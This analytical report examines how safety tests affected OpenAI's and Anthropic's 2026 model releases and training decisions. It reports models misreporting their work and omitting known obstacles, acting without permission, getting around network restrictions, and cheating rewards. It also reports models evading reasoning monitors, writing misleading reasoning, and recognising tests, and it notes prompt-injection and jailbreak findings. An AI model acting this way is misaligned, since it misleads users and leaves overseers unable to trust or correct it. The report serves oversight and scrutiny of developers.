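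OpenAI has since changed the access limits in a way that fits a concern about hacking. On 5 November, its *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised security model and announced wider access for trusted defenders. If the company had restricted Astra's hacking functions mainly to save computing power, it would have had little reason to keep vetting the people who wanted them.

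## Releases stopped in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had held back new models because of test results. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment evaluations went badly. Anthropic paused the general release of its new models because the classifiers meant to block misuse were not good enough. Neither company cited a dangerous capability result as its reason.

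### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra* by 鲍 (Bao), a Chinese-language summary of the Journal's report.

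Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe. Gangwar's headline is harsher, but both accounts describe a model that misled people and exceeded its instructions.

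Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, and that OpenAI had to keep models within a user's permission without making them give up too easily. For example, an agent asked to update a website may find that it lacks the password. A lazy agent stops at once, even if there is a permitted way to do the job, while an overreaching agent finds and uses a colleague's password. Training that rewards finished work could make agents less lazy but more likely to overreach. OpenAI apparently suspected something similar, because Jain said it would investigate whether its reinforcement learning environments were encouraging the right behaviour.

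The evidence that the tests caused the cancellation is fairly strong. A named executive described findings specific enough to explain why OpenAI would hold back this model. The Journal also reported the original launch month, so outsiders know roughly when the model would otherwise have been released. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the New York Times reported the cancellation too, but this adds little independent evidence about the cause if both newspapers relied on OpenAI's explanation.

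Legal pressure seems an unlikely reason for the cancellation. On the day the story appeared, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party safeguards. But OpenAI released a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference the next day, which it would probably not have done if it were trying to placate a court. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, calls Sol the first of the 6.1 series to reach the public. OpenAI also published a safety report on a third model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Because OpenAI stopped only one of the three models, a problem that testers found in that model is a better explanation than a general retreat.

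An incident the week before could also have influenced the decision. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable model after an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate matter, but leaders who had just dealt with one agent that ignored its limits may have been less willing to release another.

### Why the type of test matters

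If OpenAI has stated its reason accurately, the cancellation shows that test results can lead it to cancel a launch. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would cancel a launch because of a dangerous capability evaluation.

Part of the difference is commercial, since acting on a bad alignment result can protect sales, while acting on a worrying capability result may reduce them. Programmers do not want a coding agent that claims to have finished work it never did or changes files without permission, so the faults OpenAI reported would have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product as well as a less safe one. Most customers do not mind if a model is good at hacking, and some will pay for that skill.

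The two kinds of danger also need different remedies. If a model can attack a network, the developer can filter requests about hacking and limit full access to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. That approach works less well for a model that misleads ordinary users, because there is no suspicious request to block and vetting customers does not help. Monitoring can catch some of this behaviour, but the most direct remedy is to retrain the model, which delays its release. Even a developer that always acted on its test results might therefore cancel more launches over alignment than over capability.

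Capability may have affected the decision indirectly. GPT-6 Astra had already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, and a model that can break into well-protected systems does more harm than a less capable one when it ignores its instructions. Jain did not give this reason. She said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's internal standards for safety and alignment, and OpenAI has not said what scores those standards require.

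Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but could not judge how serious the faults were. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the case to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect its maker to sell. But Baronchelli added that nobody could tell from the published information how likely this model was to cause harm, and warned that testing agents one at a time can miss problems that appear when many work together.

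Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted outsiders to be able to examine the decision, but was more concerned about what OpenAI would do next. OpenAI had told the Journal that it would give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause, and asked for evidence that any improvement held up beyond those tests.

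### Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the cancelled model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. It may have come from the extra training OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as its frontier model for the hardest projects, so it filled the place in the range that GPT-6.1 Astra would have taken.

The reported faults of GPT-6.1 Astra can be compared with the findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reproduces the card's main points.

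| Reported fault of GPT-6.1 Astra | Closest finding on GPT-6.2 Astra | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misled users about what it had done | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work | Worse |
| Acted without permission | Similar results on most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks done by agents | Roughly level overall |

OpenAI released a model that was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect, seven weeks after it had cancelled another model partly for being less honest than GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out a known obstacle is similar to the dishonesty that contributed to the cancellation, because an agent that cannot run half of its checks and then reports that the program works has misled its user about what it did.

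This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the size of each decline matters and GPT-6.1 Astra has no public scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-6 Astra gave a misleading report on 2% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra on 10% and GPT-6.2 Astra on 3%. Both later models would be worse than the first, but OpenAI could reasonably cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra had instead scored 9%, the cancellation would have achieved little. OpenAI's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

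Press coverage suggests the decline was noticeable. The New Stack reported that in OpenAI's testing the new model concealed failed coding work twice as often. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, points out that the headline does not name the model used for comparison, which is probably GPT-6 Astra. Doubling a rate of 0.5% would also matter much less than doubling a rate of 20%.

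Permission is harder to assess, because similar results on most tests could hide a decline on the few that concern it. OpenAI does test for this fault. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections on whether the model respects warnings, respects automatic review of its actions, and avoids deceiving users. If OpenAI published the results of the same tests for the cancelled model, outsiders could check whether the retraining had worked.

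Two other findings make the alignment scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. This is plausible but hard to measure, since a model may notice a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. That possibility makes Barez's request for evidence from beyond the tests more important. Mowshowitz says monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

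OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, a rating none of its released models had reached before. It also rated both Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for hacking. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credits it with more monitoring and alignment checks in response to the self-improvement rating, but doubts they would be enough if they were really needed. The ratings probably affected the safeguards, but they are not known to have delayed a launch.

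### An outside test that changed a safeguard

One of the best-documented effects of testing on GPT-6.2 Astra came from SecureBio, the non-profit that had also tested ChatGPT agent. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates, which most such cases lack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
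| 6 November | OpenAI provides updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio did not find a large increase in biological ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test on which experts average 21.6%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, and did worse than that model on some other biology tests. The important finding was that, in one test with the outer filters switched off, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting dangerous sequences past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Earlier models had refused all such requests. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which reduced the immediate risk but could still have taught the user a method.

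Within a week of SecureBio reporting this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. OpenAI might have noticed the weakness anyway, since it separately reported adjusting refusals after finding that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak. But the timing and the close match between the finding and the change are good evidence that an outside test influenced a safeguard before launch.

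The repair had little effect for most customers, because every version with the full set of filters had already refused these requests. It adds protection when someone gets past the filters or when OpenAI has switched them off for trusted users. The test that prompted the repair was also a safeguard test. OpenAI could make the repair without any delay to the launch that outsiders can detect, whereas the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were apparently too extensive for a quick repair.

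### Anthropic's paused releases

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers were inadequate (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model during further testing.

The pause resulted from a safeguard test, which mattered because the models had dangerous capabilities. Bowen and colleagues had recommended withholding models with this combination of dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

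In November 2026, by Amodei's account, Anthropic had models ready before their safeguards and waited to release them. This had not happened in the 2025 cases, when Anthropic and OpenAI finished their biology safeguards in time to launch Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent with them in place. In June 2026, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked many harmless questions, rather than taking longer to make them precise. It could perhaps have done the same in November, but either broader filters would not have solved the problem or the company thought they would make the product too much worse.

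Anthropic paused releases voluntarily. It had removed its commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, so the decision depended on its leaders' judgement, as it had with Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic has not published a score that the classifiers must reach before releases resume, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company became more willing to accept their faults.

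Limiting internal use addresses risks that a filter on customers' requests does not, such as a model misbehaving while working on Anthropic's own code, or staff relying on a model that the company does not yet understand. Anthropic took a similar step in February, when it kept Mythos Preview out of internal tools for 24 hours of alignment tests. The new limit is harder to classify, because further testing could mean tests of capability, alignment or both.

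The paused releases and a six-week delay to a training run were separate decisions, though some press reports merged them. A company can pause releases without delaying training, and vice versa. Merging the two suggests that weak misuse filters had stopped Anthropic from training models, which is not what Amodei wrote.

### Costs and motives

OpenAI's cancellation was closer to a delay. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship, assuming the company would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI also kept the base model for later use, so it did not lose everything it had spent on training.

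GPT-6.1 Sol further reduced the income OpenAI lost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes a model that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price, which gave customers a reason to stay. But Sol could not fully replace the lost income, because a customer who moved the same workload from Astra to Sol would pay OpenAI 80% less. Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra. OpenAI also gave up several weeks in which it could have sold a stronger agent than its competitors expected. These losses were moderate, and much smaller than if OpenAI had abandoned the product for good.

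The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate, because it had announced no launch date for the paused models and had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. The company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have expected a short pause or thought it made an expensive accident less likely, and some may have taken it as a sign that the unreleased models were very powerful. The rise makes it difficult to argue that the company must have been sincere because the decision was so costly, though it does not show that Anthropic paused to benefit investors.

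Anthropic had other reasons to appear cautious. Critics were publicly calling it unsafe, and employees at both companies were reportedly worried that their strongest unreleased models could not be released safely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, when both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, Anthropic differed from OpenAI and insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. New test results or the criticism could explain why Anthropic had changed its position by November.

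Amodei's own theory of how Anthropic influences the industry implies that the pause is less costly than it looks. He argues that responsible practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers and press attention, which pushes competitors to adopt the same practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both claims can be true, but if caution helps the company recruit, that benefit offsets some of the lost revenue.

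Amodei's essay suggests that Anthropic also wanted to set an example. In it he proposed legislation on risk assessments, outside testing and the pace of AI development, and presented Anthropic's actions as showing that it believes in those principles. He did not argue for a general halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. This motive could explain why Anthropic announced the pause when it did and described it as part of a wider programme. It explains less well why the company singled out its misuse classifiers, since admitting that a safeguard is inadequate is an awkward way to advertise caution. Most likely, Anthropic paused because of the test results and publicised the pause to support its political campaign.

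Almost everything known about the causes of both decisions comes from the companies that made them. Amodei wants evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier developer, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check whether the classifiers fell short and whether anyone had planned an earlier launch. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the OpenAI cancellation was a small step and doubted that voluntary measures would be enough. Newman-Griffis said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see" and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

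## Whether test results changed how models were trained

After GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests, OpenAI cancelled its launch and said it would train the same base model further. Changes to training are harder for outsiders to see than a cancelled launch, but they can matter more because they alter the model. A developer might respond to a test result by removing hazardous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse more requests, changing the rewards or examples that led to bad behaviour, or delaying or abandoning a training run.

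A test can only have affected training that came after it. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Reinforcement learning and most refusal training come later. Nobody can test a model before pretraining it, so only results from earlier models can have changed its pretraining data or when pretraining began. Changes to refusals are easier to connect to a test, because developers can still make them in the last weeks before launch.

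### Removing hazardous material from the data

Refusals and filters leave dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a jailbreak may reach it. Once a model has a capability, removing it is extremely hard, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Several groups have therefore tried to prevent models from learning such knowledge in the first place.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic. A small language model scored each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers removed every document above a chosen score. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and gave both a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model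 got 33.7% of the questions right and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so:

*share of hazardous knowledge lost = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%*

The filtered model did not do significantly worse than the unfiltered one on general knowledge, prose or code. But the experiment is a weak guide to frontier models, because even the unfiltered model scored only about nine points better than guessing and so had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The researchers also left open whether an attacker could restore the knowledge with further training.

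A capability test changed training in a small way when it affected the researchers' choice of filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been best at recognising harmful documents in a trial on artificial examples. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filtering, so they went back to using the small model alone. This was a research decision, and Chen and colleagues do not report using the filter on a Claude model sold to customers.

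*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested a way to filter training data that takes less computation. According to EleutherAI's web summary, checking documents against a list of blocked terms cleared about 90% of them immediately, and a small classifier examined those that contained two or more of the terms. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that filtering makes open-weight models safer even when an attacker trains them on harmful text.

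Removing whole documents also discards useful material, since a dangerous passage may appear in an otherwise harmless text. The token-level study removed only the offending words and did less damage to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. It also cites earlier findings that it can be harder to teach a model to refuse questions about a subject when the model has had less exposure to it.

OpenAI used a filter of this kind on the training data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to a company statement quoted in Fortune (2025). OpenAI reused existing filters, so it cannot have developed them in response to the tests of gpt-oss, including the experiment in which it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. In the quoted statement, OpenAI does not say how much knowledge it removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune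 that the large companies could easily do this kind of filtering, but "who knows if they do it". The training data section of GPT-6 Astra's system card mentions reducing personal information, but not removing material about hacking or biology.

Anthropic probably ran its experiment more because of its safety framework than because of any one test result. Chen and colleagues give the Responsible Scaling Policy as their reason and cite no score. Before they published in August 2025, Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help with biological weapons, which would have made the work seem more urgent. But their method came from misuse classifiers Anthropic was already developing, and they used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment looks like part of the same early preparation that produced the ASL-3 safeguards.

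Developers also have a commercial reason not to filter, because some customers have a legitimate use for the knowledge. If Anthropic had removed hacking knowledge from the training data of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, vetted defenders would have lost it too. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason, and describes an alternative that the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, only a separate group of artificial neurons learns from it, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The developer can later delete that group or leave it in place for trusted users. With four such groups, one training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations.

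In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the material, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. Anthropic has not applied the method to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

### Teaching a model to refuse

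The clearest links between a test finding and a change in training involve refusals. The example with the best-established dates is OpenAI's quick repair of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's report on DNA screening.

At OpenAI, some safeguard testing has become part of training. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, an automated attacker called GPT-Red invents ways to manipulate the company's models, and OpenAI trains the models to resist them. Hidden instructions in web pages and other outside material hijacked Astra in 0.21% of OpenAI's tests, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside company Gray Swan found a smaller relative improvement. Attackers who had 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 8.5% of cases with Astra and 27% with Sol.

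These results changed the model, since successful attacks are used in the next round of training. But they came from safeguard tests. OpenAI was using GPT-Red before it rated any model Critical for hacking, so Astra's Critical rating cannot have been the original reason for the work, though it may have made it more urgent.

### Changing data and rewards to correct bad behaviour

OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment at every stage, from the mix of pretraining data to the way it graded the model's work in reinforcement learning. According to the system card, OpenAI trained Astra on many examples of how the company's rules of conduct apply in realistic situations, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training. The card does not identify what OpenAI changed in the pretraining data or which earlier result led to the change.

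Astra did behave much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. The table gives the share of cases in which each model misbehaved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
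| Caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase in realistic office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The improvement was not universal. In replays of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra's searches for passwords and other credentials drew more warnings than Sol's.

These scores are evidence that OpenAI's training methods worked, but they don't show why the company chose those methods. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the results came too late to affect its training. It wrote another test, with tempting but forbidden targets, after the Hugging Face incident, and says it did not build training tasks to match. That made the test more informative, but it also means the tests that give the best evidence about Astra are the least likely to have affected its training.

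The Hugging Face incident may also have prompted changes, but only in the later stages of training. OpenAI was testing Astra's hacking ability by early August 2026, so it must have chosen most of the pretraining data well before the July break-in. It could still have changed the grading in reinforcement learning after the break-in, when it paused that stage for two weeks. The system card does not say when the changes were made.

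During reinforcement learning, Astra became better at controlling its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI is investigating the cause and whether it can reverse the trend in future training runs. If it succeeds, a published measurement will have led to a change in training, though the measurement again concerns alignment and monitoring more than dangerous capability.

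Google is not known to have changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's training after the model set off the hacking alert.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

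Anthropic is using the delay to its next model mainly to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. According to a TechCrunch report quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the company is fixing vulnerabilities, setting up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and replacing outside software with its own. It is also cleaning up its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments.

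*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Unlike the product engineers Anthropic reassigned in the spring, these employees came from the teams that build its models, so the transfer directly reduces its capacity to train new ones.

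As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called this an experiment. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, but it gives staff time to find problems before they use the model to help build its successor.

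Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will recover some of the time, though, because smaller research projects are continuing. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has neither named the delayed model nor given a launch date for it. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether the model reaches customers later than it otherwise would have, and by how much.

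### Whether a test prompted the delay

Amodei said the delay did not result from a safety or security incident, or from a credible concern that one had happened. A test result could still have caused it, but he did not mention one in the passage. Anthropic must have assessed its alignment and security somehow to conclude that they were below the standard it wanted, but it has not said whether it used scores, an audit or its leaders' general judgement.

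One possible influence is a finding by METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR published its conclusions a few weeks before the essay. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. This is close to the danger that the AI research threshold in Anthropic's current policy is meant to address, though METR measured progress on only one kind of task.

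METR's finding would explain the 14-day wait better than it would explain the postponed run. If AI is speeding up its own development, an obvious response is to limit how soon each new model can work on the next. The finding would not explain as well why Anthropic concentrated on protecting its weights. But nobody at Anthropic has publicly given it as the reason for either measure, and the wait also matches a law Amodei proposed in the same essay.

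Alignment research matches part of the work more closely. Anthropic's experiment with training environments that allowed cheating gave it a reason to clean up such environments, and the summer's incidents had exposed gaps in its alignment audits. This is consistent with Amodei's denial, because Anthropic could have acted on what it learned from earlier incidents without having had a new one.

Other explanations do not depend on any finding. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as a cover, somebody would probably expose it. The only public evidence that the run was due to start in November is Amodei's statement, made after the decision. Still, an ordinary gap between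 runs would not explain why Anthropic moved more than 100 people out of the teams that build its models.

Criticism probably contributed. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day of its stock market debut, 11 days before the essay, to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. Prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. Anthropic was rumoured to have made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but the company had not confirmed the rumours and some experts thought they were exaggerated.

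Most likely, several years of findings, the summer's incidents and outside pressure together persuaded Anthropic's leaders that they were not ready. No public evidence shows that a different score on any one test would have let the run start in November. Critics who want a much longer halt care less about its cause than its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

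### Deciding in advance what would stop a run

Outsiders can trace some refusal training to a particular finding within days. They can trace changes in rewards to a general problem, such as cheating, but rarely to one result. This is because developers change many things at once and seldom publish a comparison with a model trained without the change. No public case links a released model's pretraining data or schedule to a specific dangerous capability result.

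A rule agreed beforehand would make the connection easier to see. Alaga and Schuett proposed one in 2023, under which a developer whose model failed a set of evaluations would pause certain work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Anthropic's delay was different because the company announced no failed evaluation and the delay placed no obligation on rivals.

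OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related proposal in November 2026, based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text. Each company would set limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's own loss figures. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Neither company has such a limit in force. Loss also leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and still train a model that was much better at hacking.

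## Models never released and what the public record leaves out

Outsiders know about Anthropic's postponed training run because its chief executive chose to write about it. A developer that abandons a model usually has no duty to tell anyone, so the known cases may be a small and unrepresentative share of the decisions that tests have affected.

Suppose a company trains ten models and tests them for dangerous abilities. It quietly drops the three that do alarmingly well and launches the other seven, each with a system card explaining why the model is safe to release. Outsiders see only the seven launches, and this selection problem leads them to conclude that the tests never stop anything, although they stopped 30% of the models.

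If careful companies drop models in private, their public records will show only approvals. A careless company that launched everything it trained would have the same record. An unbroken run of approvals, which normally counts against a company, would therefore not be evidence either way.

Outsiders can also give the tests too much credit. Suppose only one of the three dropped models alarmed the testers, while the second was barely better than its predecessor and the third cost too much to run. If the company later says it held back all three for safety, the apparent rate is again 30%, but it dropped only 10% of its models because of the tests. The company has a reason to cite safety, since caution sounds better than a disappointing training run. An outsider who knows that the company dropped three of its ten models, but not why, can conclude only that it dropped between zero and three because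 of the tests.

### Shelved models and the reasons given

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it that year. According to some accounts, the company wanted more time for internal safety testing and did not want to set off a race to build more powerful models. Other accounts mention only the race. In March 2023, Anthropic said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research, and that it had started offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

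The timing fits the worry about a race slightly better. OpenAI started a race when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released a version of Claude in March 2023. But those months also gave Anthropic time for more testing, so the dates don't settle the question.

Neither reason involves a bad test result. A company that wants more testing does not yet have the evidence it needs, and even a harmless model could start a race if it impressed competitors enough. The decision was probably expensive, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a leading chatbot before OpenAI did. A developer can therefore accept a commercial loss for safety reasons without a dangerous capability result prompting it.

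Companies held back other models for reasons unrelated to safety. According to press reports, OpenAI dropped a model code-named Arrakis in 2023 because it ran less efficiently than hoped. That November, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, which is consistent with a concern about cost. Meta postponed Llama 4 Behemoth in 2025 after its engineers reportedly struggled to improve it enough. Its absence was obvious because Meta had already announced it. Someone counting only unreleased models could have mistaken either case for a safety decision. OpenAI's explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to check than most because the company released a sibling model the next day.

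OpenAI has also delayed models without the public learning why, according to sworn testimony. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his trial testimony that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that the committee's requests for information had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted.

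This testimony makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's reviews are a formality. But as Not For Private Gain points out, the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. The delays could have followed hacking results, alignment results or weak safeguards. When the committee asked for more data, it may have delayed a launch even though no test had gone badly.

Outside testers often can't fill in these gaps, because they get access by promising secrecy. METR's rules, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), allow only the researchers directly involved to know a non-public model's abilities, its testing schedule, or even which developer METR is working with. Those researchers refer to such models by code names. If a company abandoned a model after METR tested it, most of METR's staff might not know.

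### Staff doubts about the strongest internal models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

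The sources described two technical problems. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading version of it for the people or systems monitoring them. OpenAI had publicly reported a milder form of the second problem in GPT-6 Astra, which makes the anonymous accounts more believable.

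Mills's article is good evidence that powerful unreleased models exist and that many people close to them are worried. Amodei's disclosure six days later that Anthropic had paused releases supports part of this. But Mills does not identify a model, a test or a score, so the article can't show that a particular result stopped a launch. The companies were still debating what to do, and some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

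The evidence the sources describe also mainly concerns alignment and control. They said recent advances in fields including cybersecurity had shocked researchers, but that is not the same as a model crossing a published threshold.

The sources also have a selection problem. Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason than others to speak to a journalist. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and cited its delay to pretraining.

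### Use inside the company after a launch stops

A company that cancels a launch can still use the model. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Employees can also use such a model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Some people at the companies want to make this arrangement permanent by reserving future frontier models for internal use and giving outsiders access only through products built with them.

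Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the risk of customer misuse, but does much less to prevent theft of the weights or harm that the model causes by itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a misaligned model setting up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or corrupting the training of the next model. Both could happen long before a launch. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

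OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident, and it later ended internal use of the model too. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before launch could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Internal use also makes a cancelled launch weaker evidence that a company made a sacrifice. A withheld model earns nothing from customers, but it may speed up the company's research enough to make up for some of the lost revenue. The company might even prefer to keep a very capable model from competitors. The evidence is stronger if the company also limits its own use, as Anthropic did with one model in November.

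METR has tried assessing companies instead of launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat this periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model. These assessments could reveal a dangerous model that customers never see, but the companies had to approve any private information before METR published it.

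### Evaluators inside the companies

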